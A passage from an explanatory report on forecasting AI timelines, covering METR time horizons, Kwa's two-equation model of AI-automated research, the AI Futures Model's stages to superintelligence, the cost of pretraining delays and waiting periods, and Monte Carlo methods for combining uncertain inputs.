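Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, raises a different possibility, that multiplying a task's human time by a given factor doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best AIs crossed that easy range after GPT-4, which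 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes, and this must have made growth look faster than it was. It can't explain the later growth, from an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later, because all of that was beyond the easy range.

Forecasts based on superexponential growth have had a mixed record so far. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post noted that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached 4 hours by the end of that year. The commenter took this as strong evidence against the line and couldn't see how a model with eight times GPT-5's horizon would appear in time. No such model did, so that particular line was too steep. But Mythos Preview reached about seven times GPT-5's horizon by the following April, which works out to a doubling every three months or less. That is much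 closer to the line's pace than to the old trend of doubling every seven months.

The two shapes will be hard to tell apart before the difference matters. Extended back 21 months from April 2026, the two curves in the table differ by a factor of about 2.4, while METR's 95% interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a factor of more than four. Pooling many models helps, but a change in the task set can also shift the trend. A forecaster can reasonably put weight on both shapes, and should say how much. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is to guess that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the trend since 2019 would continue for about another seven years, but the faster one that began in 2024 would end before the 37 months were up.

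### How far METR can still measure

The horizon is becoming harder to measure as the shape of its curve becomes more important. METR has to pay people for longer to time them on longer tasks. The January 2026 version had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had human times for only 5 and estimated the rest. Confirming that an AI had reached the work-year target would mean paying several experts to each spend a year on the same project.

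A test also stops being informative when an AI passes nearly everything in it. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which Cotra attributed to the benchmark being nearly saturated. If 16 hours is also the ceiling for the 80% horizon, a horizon starting at 3 hours can double about 2.4 times before reaching it. At four months per doubling, that would happen in early 2027. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have given up on the measure by then, and that nobody would be able to tell whether horizons were rising sharply or still doubling at a steady rate.

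Most of METR's tasks are in software, and time horizons in other domains can be far shorter. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceive images poorly. That gap is five to seven doublings, so even if this skill improves as fast as software skills do, it lags behind them by about two years. The lag may not matter for the Automated Coder, but it does for a milestone like TED-AI that covers nearly all cognitive work.

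Software work may be harder than the tests suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. Starting from 12 minutes in October 2026, the horizon would need 13.3 doublings to reach a work-year, which at four months each would take until March 2031. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations imply. If so, four months per doubling is too short.

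The factor of 133 probably exaggerates the gap. The 26.7 hours is a conversion from Epoch Capabilities Index scores, not a METR measurement. With the 3 hours reported for Mythos Preview instead, the gap is about fifteenfold. Critics also told Naam that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no AI could reach an 80% success rate at any task length. Even so, a fifteenfold gap is nearly four doublings, or 16 months. Anyone using time horizons has to allow for it, either by starting from a lower horizon or by setting a higher target.

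Because of these problems, Lifland and colleagues now give coding uplift the most weight, though they concede that time horizons are easier to measure. They were surprised that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and found this somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three independent groups had made the estimates, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before settling on some of those inputs.

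All three extrapolations also assume that the inputs that drove past growth will keep growing at the same rate. Supplies of chips, money and researchers may not keep up, which would lengthen the doubling time. AI that does research could shorten it, and may already be doing so. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a benchmark index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of the speedup but has no decisive evidence. The three-input formula doesn't include this feedback, so a forecaster who expects it has to model it separately.

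## Modelling how AI speeds up its own development

A forecaster who models the research behind a trend, instead of extending the trend, can estimate how much a shortage of chips, money or staff would delay a milestone and how much AI's own research would bring it forward. The model can also account for ideas getting harder to find, because researchers use up the easy improvements first and then make less progress with the same effort. AI's contribution counteracts this slowdown and grows over time, because AI can do more of the research as it improves.

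The *AI 2027* timeline model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled the output of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, as though ideas never got harder to find. The AI Futures Project corrected this in December 2025 and also lowered its estimates of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. Together these changes moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder about two years later. Counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out, added roughly another year.

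### Kwa's two equations

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published a simpler version with eight parameters in a METR note. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the simpler model, which is small enough to work through by hand.

Kwa models AI research as a list of tasks that must all get done, where AI can do a fraction f of them and people work only on the rest. If 100 people are spread evenly over 100 tasks and AI takes over 40 of them, the people move to the other 60, and each remaining task gets 1.67 people instead of one. Kwa assumes that AI finishes its tasks so quickly that nobody waits for them, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another. The labour side of research then goes 1.67 times as fast. In general, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is Amdahl's law, originally a rule about computer hardware. The speed-up is 2 at 50% automation,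 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

The equation for software progress is

S′ = [L ÷ (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

- S is software efficiency, meaning how much ability a company gets from a given amount of computation, and S′ is how much S rises per year.
- L is the amount of human labour, so L ÷ (1 − f) is human labour concentrated on the tasks AI can't do.
- C is computing power.
- α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power add to research output.
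- β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

With α at 0.21, roughly the middle of Kwa's range, doubling the labour raises research output by only 16%. With ζ at 0.69, doubling the computing power raises it by 61%. With β at 0.65, the company needs 57% more research output each time software efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. A one-off doubling of research output therefore speeds up growth only temporarily, eventually leaving software about 2.9 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been.

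The other equation turns ability into automation:

f = σ(v × [ln(C × S) − ln E])

C × S is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, and v is how fast automation increases as AI improves. Effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v) for AI to go from doing 50% of the tasks to 73%, and by the same factor again for each of the next steps, to 88%, 95%, 98% and 99.3%. If 1/v is 3, that factor is about 20.

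Kwa chose this curve partly because it is the simplest. It also fits the intuition that once AI does most of the work, each further improvement removes a constant fraction of what is left for people.

The two equations form a feedback loop. A higher S raises f, which concentrates human labour on fewer tasks and makes S rise faster. Kwa sets the parameters as follows.

| Parameter | Value or range |
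|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency (S) in January 2026 | 5-fold a year |
| Share of research tasks AI could do (f) in January 2026 | 25–50% |
| 1/v | 1.5–4.2 |
| Labour's share of research output, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12–0.35 |
| α + ζ | 0.8–1 |
| β | 0.3–1 |
| Human labour (L) | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power (C) | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then 2-fold, slowing to 1.25-fold by 2058 |

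Kwa describes these values as "basically educated guesses", taken from other timeline models and from asking around.

### One run by hand

Suppose AI could do 40% of research tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 3. The log odds, ln[f ÷ (1 − f)], rise by 1 whenever ln(C × S) rises by 1/v. They are −0.41 at 40% automation and 4.60 at 99%, so they have to rise by 5 to reach 99%. The natural log of effective compute therefore has to rise by 5 × 3 = 15, which means effective compute has to grow by a factor of about 3.3 million.

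Effective compute initially grows 2.6 × 5 = 13-fold a year, which is a logarithmic growth rate of ln 13 = 2.57 a year. At that rate, AI takes 15 ÷ 2.57 = 5.8 years to reach 99%, which puts the date around November 2031. This estimate only extrapolates a trend. To see what the omitted effects do, one can add them one at a time and step the equations forward in time with α = 0.21, ζ = 0.69 and β = 0.65.

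| What the calculation allows for | AI does 99% of research tasks |
|---|---|
| Effective compute grows 13-fold every year | November 2031 |
| Computing power grows more slowly from 2029 | March 2032 |
| Software progress also depends on staff and computing power, and ideas get harder to find | Early 2034 |
| AI also does a growing share of the research | Mid-2033 |

The net effect in this run is a delay. Slower growth in computing power directly adds four months, and ideas getting harder to find, combined with slower-growing inputs, adds nearly two more years. AI's help saves only eight or nine months.

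Kwa's median for 99% automation is 2032 (the note gives both the middle and the end of the year). The run above gives a later date mainly because it sets 1/v to 3, slightly above the middle of the range. With 1/v at 2.85, the exact middle, the same steps give the end of 2032.

AI could do nearly all the research and still speed it up relatively little, because the company would have far more labour but the same chips to share out. Going from 40% to 99% automation multiplies effective labour by 60, but with an exponent of 0.21 that gives a speedup of only 2.4 times. At the top of Kwa's range for α, the speedup is 4.2 times.

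These settings may already understate the feedback. In the run, AI makes software research only about 1.2 times as productive in November 2026, well below the 1.7-fold acceleration of overall progress that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report on Anthropic.

If L is zero in the first equation, research output is zero, however good the AI is. The model therefore always needs people, so a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all of them, strictly speaking never arrives. Kwa still reads the results as forecasts of an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher, using the 99% milestone as a stand-in. That is reasonable if the last 1% is a matter of oversight or habit, but it would be misleading if the last 1% were the decisions about what to research.

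### The fuller model

The AI Futures Project separates those decisions from the rest of the work and divides its model into three stages, which share the same formulas but have different driving forces.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding. The forecasters use time horizons, coding uplift and revenue to estimate how much effective compute such an AI would need. They then simulate how fast effective compute grows, allowing for slower growth in inputs and for AI's help with its own development.

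In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, which produces a Superhuman AI Researcher. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding has sped up research, how good the AI's taste already was when it mastered coding, and how quickly taste improves from there.

The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. In some simulations this stage takes only months. In others the acceleration fades, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the company has acquired much more computing power.

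Coding and research taste need to be modelled separately because they run into different limits. Automated coders let a company write its experiments faster, but the experiments still have to run on its chips, and once waiting for chips is the main delay, more coders hardly help. Adding coders also has diminishing returns. With Kokotajlo's settings, having a hundred times as many coders helps about as much as making the existing coders ten times faster. In December 2025, the model with those settings forecast that tenfold speed-up for May 2030, when AI would have about the research taste of the median researcher at an AI company.

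Better research taste lets a company make more progress with the same chips. If the company can run only 50 large experiments a month, a researcher who picks the 50 most informative ones can add more progress than a thousand extra programmers. This is why the AI Futures Project expects taste to drive any very fast acceleration.

### When better taste could be enough

Suppose AI has taken over all the research, and computing power and coding ability then stay fixed. The only thing still improving is taste. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on a race between two numbers. Each doubling of effective compute multiplies research taste by 2^m, which helps, and makes further improvements harder to find by a factor of 2^β, which hurts. Working through the growth equation, each doubling of research speed takes

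2^(β ÷ m − 1)

times as long as the one before. If m is larger than β, the doublings get shorter and research accelerates with no new chips at all. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

Its median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, so each doubling would take about 20% longer than the last. If the first took six months, the next three would take 7.2, 8.6 and 10.4 months. In the older *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last. If the first took six months, the next three would take 4.2, 2.9 and 2.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 20 months. This calculation ignores the limits of intelligence, which real progress would hit before then.

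In the median case, taste would need to improve only 27% faster per doubling of effective compute than the forecasters guessed for the doublings to stop getting longer. Given the forecasters' uncertainty, the doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations, and 17% of simulations were at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model.

Nobody has measured how fast research taste improves at this level. The AI Futures Project estimated the rate, which determines whether there is a runaway, by analogy with how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures.

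Kwa's model can't produce a runaway of this kind. With staff and computing power fixed, a runaway would require α × v to exceed β. At the most favourable ends of Kwa's ranges, α × v is 0.35 ÷ 1.5, or 0.23, and β is 0.3. The forecast of 2032 therefore doesn't depend on a software-driven explosion, and disbelief in such an explosion is not in itself a reason to reject the forecast.

In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project began simulating another source of delay, the training run that puts software improvements to use. A better training method doesn't help a company's researchers until the company has used it to train a model. The change makes very fast takeoffs less likely in their model.

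### The two models side by side

| Assumption | Kwa's model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace of automation | Effective compute, with software efficiency starting at 5-fold growth a year | Effective compute, with the requirement for an Automated Coder estimated from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue |
| Whether AI ever does all the coding | No, it only gets closer | Yes, because the S-shaped curve levels off above 100% (at 105% by default) |
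| Whether extra work on one task can make up for too little on another | Not at all | Slightly |
| How fast AI does the tasks it has taken over | Fast enough that nobody waits for it | Somewhat faster than people at first, then faster over time |
| Labour and computing power | More of either always helps | Each limits the value of the other, so unlimited computing power would not bring unlimited progress |
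| Time horizons that grow superexponentially | Left out | Allowed until the Automated Coder |
| Research taste | Part of the same skill as coding | A separate skill, with six or so parameters of its own |
| How far the forecast runs | Nearly full automation of AI research | Superintelligence and beyond |

Kwa made most of these choices to be conservative. The one exception Kwa names is the treatment of labour and computing power, which shortens timelines. Assuming that nobody ever waits for an AI to finish its share of the work seems to shorten them too.

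Lifland objected to the way Kwa combines labour and computing power, because it implies that a company with unlimited chips and a fixed staff would make unlimited progress. Kwa doesn't find that so implausible, since people with unlimited chips might reach superintelligence within weeks. Kwa's better reply is that the choice of formula hardly matters here, because the ratio of effective labour to computing power changes only 10-fold to 100-fold during the forecast, and the two formulas give similar answers over that range.

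Leaving out research taste matters more, but mostly after the date Kwa is trying to forecast. A model with eight parameters can give a sensible estimate of when AI will do nearly all AI research. Estimating how soon superintelligence would follow requires a model of taste, or some substitute for it, and there is much less evidence to go on. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the AI Futures Model less on that question than on timelines, and he did not trust it much on timelines.

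Neither model includes the wider economy, though AI might design better chips, help build factories and earn the money to pay for both. The AI Futures Project mentions Epoch AI's GATE model, which does include such effects and gives 2034 for AGI with its median settings.

### Whether bottlenecks hold the feedback down

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo discussed the difference between their forecasts. Erdil attributed most of it to disagreement over whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data.

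For that to happen, better AI would have to use the same resources more efficiently, by enough to produce still better AI, and the loop would have to continue through many factors of ten before it stopped. A company might then get ten years of progress in six months. Erdil puts the chance of this happening in the next three years at 10–20% and thinks the evidence can't support high confidence. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

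Kwa's equations show how much could depend on this. Suppose computing power in the run worked by hand above stays frozen at its level at the start of 2029, when AI does about 88% of research tasks. AI then does not reach 99% until the 2080s, even with staff still growing 10% a year. In this model, AI's labour is valuable mainly because it has more and more chips to use. Reaching 99% much earlier with frozen computing power would require something the model leaves out, such as rapidly improving taste.

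But the companies are still buying chips as fast as they can, and the 2032 forecast already assumes that growth in computing power slows after 2029. The objection has more force against the earliest dates. In Kwa's runs that reach 99% around 2030, each human or AI coder has much less computing power to work with than today, while in those that take until 2035, each has about the same amount. A forecast for 2027 or 2028 has to assume that a suddenly enormous workforce can make good use of a supply of chips that has barely had time to grow.

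Erdil's forecast of 2040 also seems to refer to a different event from Kwa's. "Full automation" normally covers all work, while Kwa's 99% covers only AI research, so the eight-year gap doesn't measure how much they disagree about feedback. Erdil's forecast has also moved a long way since Patel interviewed him and Tamay Besiroglu. That earlier interview opened under the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades".

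**Data.** In the AI Futures Model, data has no separate variable and implicitly improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data properly would lengthen timelines a bit, at least where companies can't rely on synthetic data. Kokotajlo thinks the two most plausible limits on current AI are inefficient use of data and the inability to keep learning on the job, but he doubts that AI has to overcome either before it can speed up research dramatically. An AI company could instead pool what all its deployed agents learn, give them huge files to work from and retrain them often. Kokotajlo expects both limits to disappear soon after research accelerates.

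This reply works only if data-hungry AI can already do the research needed to remove those limits. If that research requires the abilities the AI lacks, the loop never starts.

Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, raised a similar worry in September, suggesting that further progress might need a fundamentally new technology that existing AI could not invent. According to a Chinese-language account by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, he was answering Patel, who had asked what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. Their discussion, Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, also included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra.

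O'Neill distinguished research with a clear, measurable goal, which AI can increasingly automate, from open-ended science, where nobody can state the goal in advance. His example of open-ended science was the decision to train an AI to predict the next word of huge amounts of text, which no one reached by optimizing a score. At the time, DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games. Millidge described the problem as one of getting a self-improving AI to repeatedly set a goal, pursue it, judge the result and choose the next goal without going badly wrong.

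In Kwa's terms, both are saying that f might level off below 1. If AI could never do 5% of research tasks, Amdahl's law would limit the labour speed-up to a factor of 20, and with α at 0.21, research would be only 1.9 times as productive as with no AI. Schulman also thought models lacked judgement in research and engineering, but he expected AI to surpass top human experts at all computer-based cognitive work in perhaps three or four years. All three found it quite credible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years.

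The model also leaves out factors that could make progress faster than it predicts. Once labour becomes very cheap, companies can switch to kinds of research that need less computing power, and AI may automate the design and manufacture of chips. Mainly for these reasons, in December 2025 Lifland put the chance that superintelligence follows the Automated Coder within three years at 60%, up from the model's 43%.

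Evidence that AI is already speeding up research counts against the view that bottlenecks have made the feedback negligible. It can't settle Erdil's question, because the companies' supply of chips was growing the whole time. A better test would measure how much progress a company's AI makes with a fixed allotment of chips over several months.

Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. Progress would hit a wall if growth in both computing power and staff slowed around 2030, no one made an architectural breakthrough, and companies found nothing new worth scaling up. Those conditions are fairly demanding, but Kwa's conclusion also depends on the S-shaped curve being the right description of research. Someone who expects the curve to stop at 90% disagrees with the form of the model, and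 can't represent that view with any parameters in Kwa's ranges.

### What a six-week delay costs

Such models are also useful for comparing policies. Lifland used one to estimate that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher.

The number is so small because only pretraining stops. Anthropic's researchers keep working with help from their existing models, and whatever they discover in those six weeks can go into the next model. The company goes without a somewhat better assistant for a while, but stopping all research for six weeks would set it back close to six weeks.

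Amodei has also proposed a waiting period between training a new frontier model and using it for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, and Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for legislation. If companies keep to the rule throughout the period when AI is automating research, Lifland estimates these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
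| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A waiting period delays progress more than the one-off postponement because it applies to each new model, and each late model delays the research it would have helped with.

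Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers would keep working with an AI model slightly behind the newest one. Their results fit Lifland's, but since they used the same model, the agreement checks the calculations and not the assumptions.

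An estimated delay can be roughly right even when the forecast date is badly wrong. The forecaster runs the model with and without the interruption and subtracts one date from the other, so an error that makes both dates two years too early largely cancels out. However, an error about what drives progress would remain in the estimate. If AI improves mainly through larger pretraining runs, and little through discoveries researchers make between them, six weeks without pretraining could delay progress by nearly six weeks.

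## Putting ranges on the variables and combining them

The hand calculation with Kwa's model gave a single date, mid-2033, because every parameter had a single value. Other equally defensible values would have given other dates. To get probabilities, a forecaster gives each parameter a range, calculates the date for many combinations of values, and counts how often each date comes up.

### Where the ranges come from

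A range can come from data, a survey of informed people, or the forecaster's own judgement. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives a range and a reason for nearly every input to the model behind *AI 2027*. The table shows the inputs to the simpler of the model's two versions, with task lengths in working time. An 80% range runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

| Input | Median | 80% range | Basis |
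|---|---|---|---|
| AI's time horizon at 80% success, early 2025 | 15 minutes | None | METR's measurement |
| Doubling time of the horizon | 4.5 months | 2.5–9 months | Data, weighted by judgement |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month–1,200 years | Judgement |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours–2 years | Judgement |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5–30 months | Price data, adjusted by judgement |
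| Lead of companies' internal models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25–6 months | Judgement |

Few inputs rest on data alone. The estimated doubling time was 7 months using data since 2019, 3.5 months using data since 2024, and 2.5 months on a different software benchmark. Lifland and Jurkovic had to decide how much weight to give each trend, so an accurate label for their input mentions both the data and the weighting.

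When an input comes from a line fitted to data, a forecaster can calculate its range statistically. For cost estimates, the US Government Accountability Office's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* recommends a prediction interval, the range in which a new observation is likely to fall. This is wider than the uncertainty about the line itself, because individual observations scatter around the line.

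Forecasters can use survey answers in place of their own guesses, but this helps only if the respondents know more than they do. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked experts and superforecasters (people selected for accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) about AI spending and algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with the defaults in an Epoch AI model. Epoch AI's range for yearly growth in spending was 34–91%, while the superforecasters' was 6–11% and the experts' 6–20%. Epoch AI's range doesn't overlap with either of the others, so at least one group was far too confident. For algorithmic progress, the top of the superforecasters' range was about 1.6-fold a year and the top of Epoch AI's was about 4.5-fold. Kwa's 2026 estimate for software efficiency, a similar quantity, is 5-fold, which is above all three groups' ranges.

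Getting one distribution from the surveys of AI researchers requires fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

A forecaster who bases a range on judgement can still show the reasoning, so that readers who don't trust the result can see which guesses they would change. Lifland wanted to know how long AI would take to go from projects with automatic tests to projects with only a vague description. He started with 1 to 18 months for a smaller version of the problem, multiplied by 2 to 10 because the full problem is harder, and then by 10–50% because earlier progress would already have solved most of it. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2 months and the high ends 90, but that range is too wide, because three independent guesses will rarely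 all be at their extremes. Treating them as independent gives roughly 0.7 to 27 months. Lifland asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine them, and kept its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right.

It also helps to ask other people for their ranges. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated seven such gaps between good benchmark scores and a superhuman coder. All seven medians fell inside Lifland's 80% ranges, while two fell outside Jurkovic's, which were mostly narrower. The forecasters could be wrong too, but anyone whose range excludes a well-informed person's best guess needs a good reason.

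### Turning ranges into a distribution

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the resulting date, and repeats this thousands of times. If 3,000 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone by 2030, the model gives it a 30% chance by 2030.

Suppose a milestone requires two stages, one after the other, and each is equally likely to end at any moment while it lasts. The length of each stage then follows an exponential distribution. If the median is 2 years, half the simulated runs finish the stage within 2 years, half of the remainder finish in the next 2, and so on. To draw a length, the computer picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates 2 × log₂(1 ÷ u) years. If it picks 0.7 for the first stage and 0.2 for the second, the stages take 1.03 and 4.64 years, and that run reaches the milestone after about 5.7 years.

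This example is simple enough to solve exactly. The chance that both stages are over within t years is

1 − 2^(−t ÷ 2) × (1 + 0.347t).

| Ways to summarize the total wait | Years | Chance that both stages are over by then |
|---|---|---|
| Mode (the most likely moment) | 2.9 | 26% |
| Sum of the two medians | 4.0 | 40% |
| Median | 4.8 | 50% |
| Mean (the average over all runs) | 5.8 | 59% |

Adding the medians gives a date that is too early, because a stage can finish at most 2 years before its median but many years after it. The same thing happens in Lifland's forecast, where the medians for the seven gaps add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress, which is less than the median of their total.

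Counting from December 2026, the mode is in late 2029 and the mean is in September 2032. Two people could quote these dates from the same forecast and appear to disagree by almost three years. The mean is seldom useful for AI timelines because the mean wait is infinite if a forecast gives any chance that the milestone never arrives.

Random sampling adds a little noise. Lifland ran 5,000 simulations to test each change to the *AI 2027* model and warned that the effects on the median were not precise to within a month or two. More runs would reduce that error but would not fix a badly chosen range.

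### The shape of each input

An input's median depends on the shape of its distribution as well as its range. For most of the gaps, Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormal distributions, in which a value is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends of the range. For making the AI fast and cheap, Lifland's range in the more detailed version of the model was 1 to 48 months, so the median was √(1 × 48), or 6.9 months. A symmetric distribution with the same ends would have a median of 24.5 months, almost a year and a half longer.

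A lognormal suits a quantity whose estimate could plausibly be off by a factor of ten. It also allows values far beyond the stated range. In this case, it gives a 5% chance that the stage takes about seven years or more.

Kwa used triangular distributions, which have a peak and two hard limits. No run can use a value outside the limits, and values near them are rare. METR's note says that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation (a high 1/v) and ideas that quickly get harder to find (a high β). If "high" means above 3.6 for 1/v and above 0.9 for β, and each triangle peaks in the middle of its range, then about 10% of draws for 1/v and 4% of draws for β are high. Kwa draws the two independently, so both are high in about 1 run in 250. If every value in each range were equally likely, both would be high in about 1 run in 30.

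So late dates are rare in this model partly because of a choice of shape that few readers would notice. Lifland told Kwa that the model's probability of 99% automation before 2040 seemed implausibly high, and Kwa agreed that his own view was more uncertain.

### Inputs that move together

Inputs are often correlated. A chip shortage, for instance, could delay several stages at once. Drawing each input independently ignores such links, and GAO's *Correlation between Cost Elements* warns that ignoring them makes the range too narrow and creates "a false sense of confidence".

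In the two-stage example, suppose the same random number sets both waits, so a slow first stage always means an equally slow second one. The mean is still 5.8 years, but the 80% range widens from 1.5–11.2 years to 0.6–13.3 years. The chance that both stages finish within one year rises from 5% to 16%. A forecaster who wrongly assumed the waits were independent would miss much of the risk of very fast progress.

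The error grows with the number of stages. If n stages each have standard deviation σ (a measure of spread) and every pair has correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

With seven stages and a correlation of 0.7, the combined range is 2.3 times as wide as it would be if the stages were independent. The National Academy of Construction's *An Overview of Correlation* (2021) similarly warns that a building project's budget with many linked items can look much safer than it is.

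Lifland and Jurkovic used a correlation of 0.7 between their gaps because they thought the difficulties were probably related. Forecasters rarely have data on correlations, but GAO advises that even a nominal figure is better than none. Forecasters can also simulate the common cause. For example, one random draw determines whether there is a chip shortage, and a shortage lengthens every stage it would affect.

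Correlations between inputs also affect what an early date would imply. The AI Futures Project assumed in December 2025 that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in research taste. With Lifland's settings, 17% of all simulations are at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model, compared with about 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was positive. If coding takes longer to automate, companies will have built up far more computing power by then, and the final acceleration could be faster. A negative correlation like that would narrow the total range, so assuming independence would overstate the uncertainty.

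### Averaging across models

Forecasters are also uncertain about which model to use. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues each ran three versions of the simulation, with the requirement for an Automated Coder based on coding uplift, revenue or time horizons, and gave each version a weight. The model then combined the results into a mixture, in which the chance of reaching the milestone by any date is the weighted average of the chances from the three versions.

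A reader copied some of Kokotajlo's figures from the AI Futures Project's website. The uplift version had a weight of 49.9%, a median of October 2027 and an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031. Its 50% chance of an Automated Coder by October 2027 therefore added about 25 percentage points to the combined chance. If the other two versions each gave a 40% chance by then, they would add another 20 points, for a total of 45%.

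Averaging the dates instead can produce a date that is very unlikely under every model. If one model gives a date close to 2028 and another a date close to 2040, their equally weighted average is 2034, whereas an equally weighted mixture keeps both possibilities.

A mixture doesn't become more confident than its components just because they are similar. Kokotajlo made his final forecast slightly more confident himself because the three methods gave such similar dates. His final 80% range was 39 months wide, compared with 54 months for the uplift version alone.

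That would be sound if the methods had independent errors. Averaging three equally good independent estimates reduces the typical error by 42%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, averaging reduces the typical error by only 11%. Kokotajlo called the methods independent because he guessed the parameters before seeing the results, but a general optimism about AI could still have influenced all his guesses.

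The methods set the capability an Automated Coder needs in different ways, but they all use the same simulation, with the same projections of computing power and staff, to turn that capability into a date. AI Futures Project member Halstead noted that nobody had updated those projections since December 2025, and he had since come to expect more spending on AI. If he is right, all three dates are too late for the same reason, and comparing them would not expose the error.

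The agreement does make it less likely that a peculiarity of one trend, such as METR's choice of tasks, determines the date.

### From the model's output to a final forecast

The last step is to adjust the result by judgement to produce an all-things-considered forecast. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and limits on data. His experience with the previous model supported the change. That model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, he had instinctively moved the date to 2030, and he had since come to think the later date looked better.

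Kokotajlo's intuition and some private information suggested earlier dates than the model's, but he also thought he should err on the side of caution, which meant later dates. He kept the median and widened both tails, giving about a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of still having no AGI in 2050.

FutureSearch moved its April 2025 median from 2032 to 2033 because, according to *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, governments might intervene, AI companies might stumble, or those companies might not make a superhuman coder their top priority. A forecast that assumes no slowdown should leave out government intervention, so forecasters need to list their adjustments if others are to compare their final dates.

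People who supply a model's inputs may not believe its output. The tournament's forecasters expected transformative AI later than Epoch AI's model predicted, even when the model used their own inputs.

One objection is that adjusting the model's output by judgment returns the forecast to intuition. Lifland's adjustment was about a year and a half, as large as the effect of many of the parameters his team had estimated. If a forecaster can move the date that far on instinct, the model may add little to the forecast. One reader of the December forecasts complained to the AI Futures Project about Kokotajlo's account of weighing the model against his intuition, asking why anyone should trust him if he didn't trust his own thoughts. The reader wanted small, testable predictions instead.

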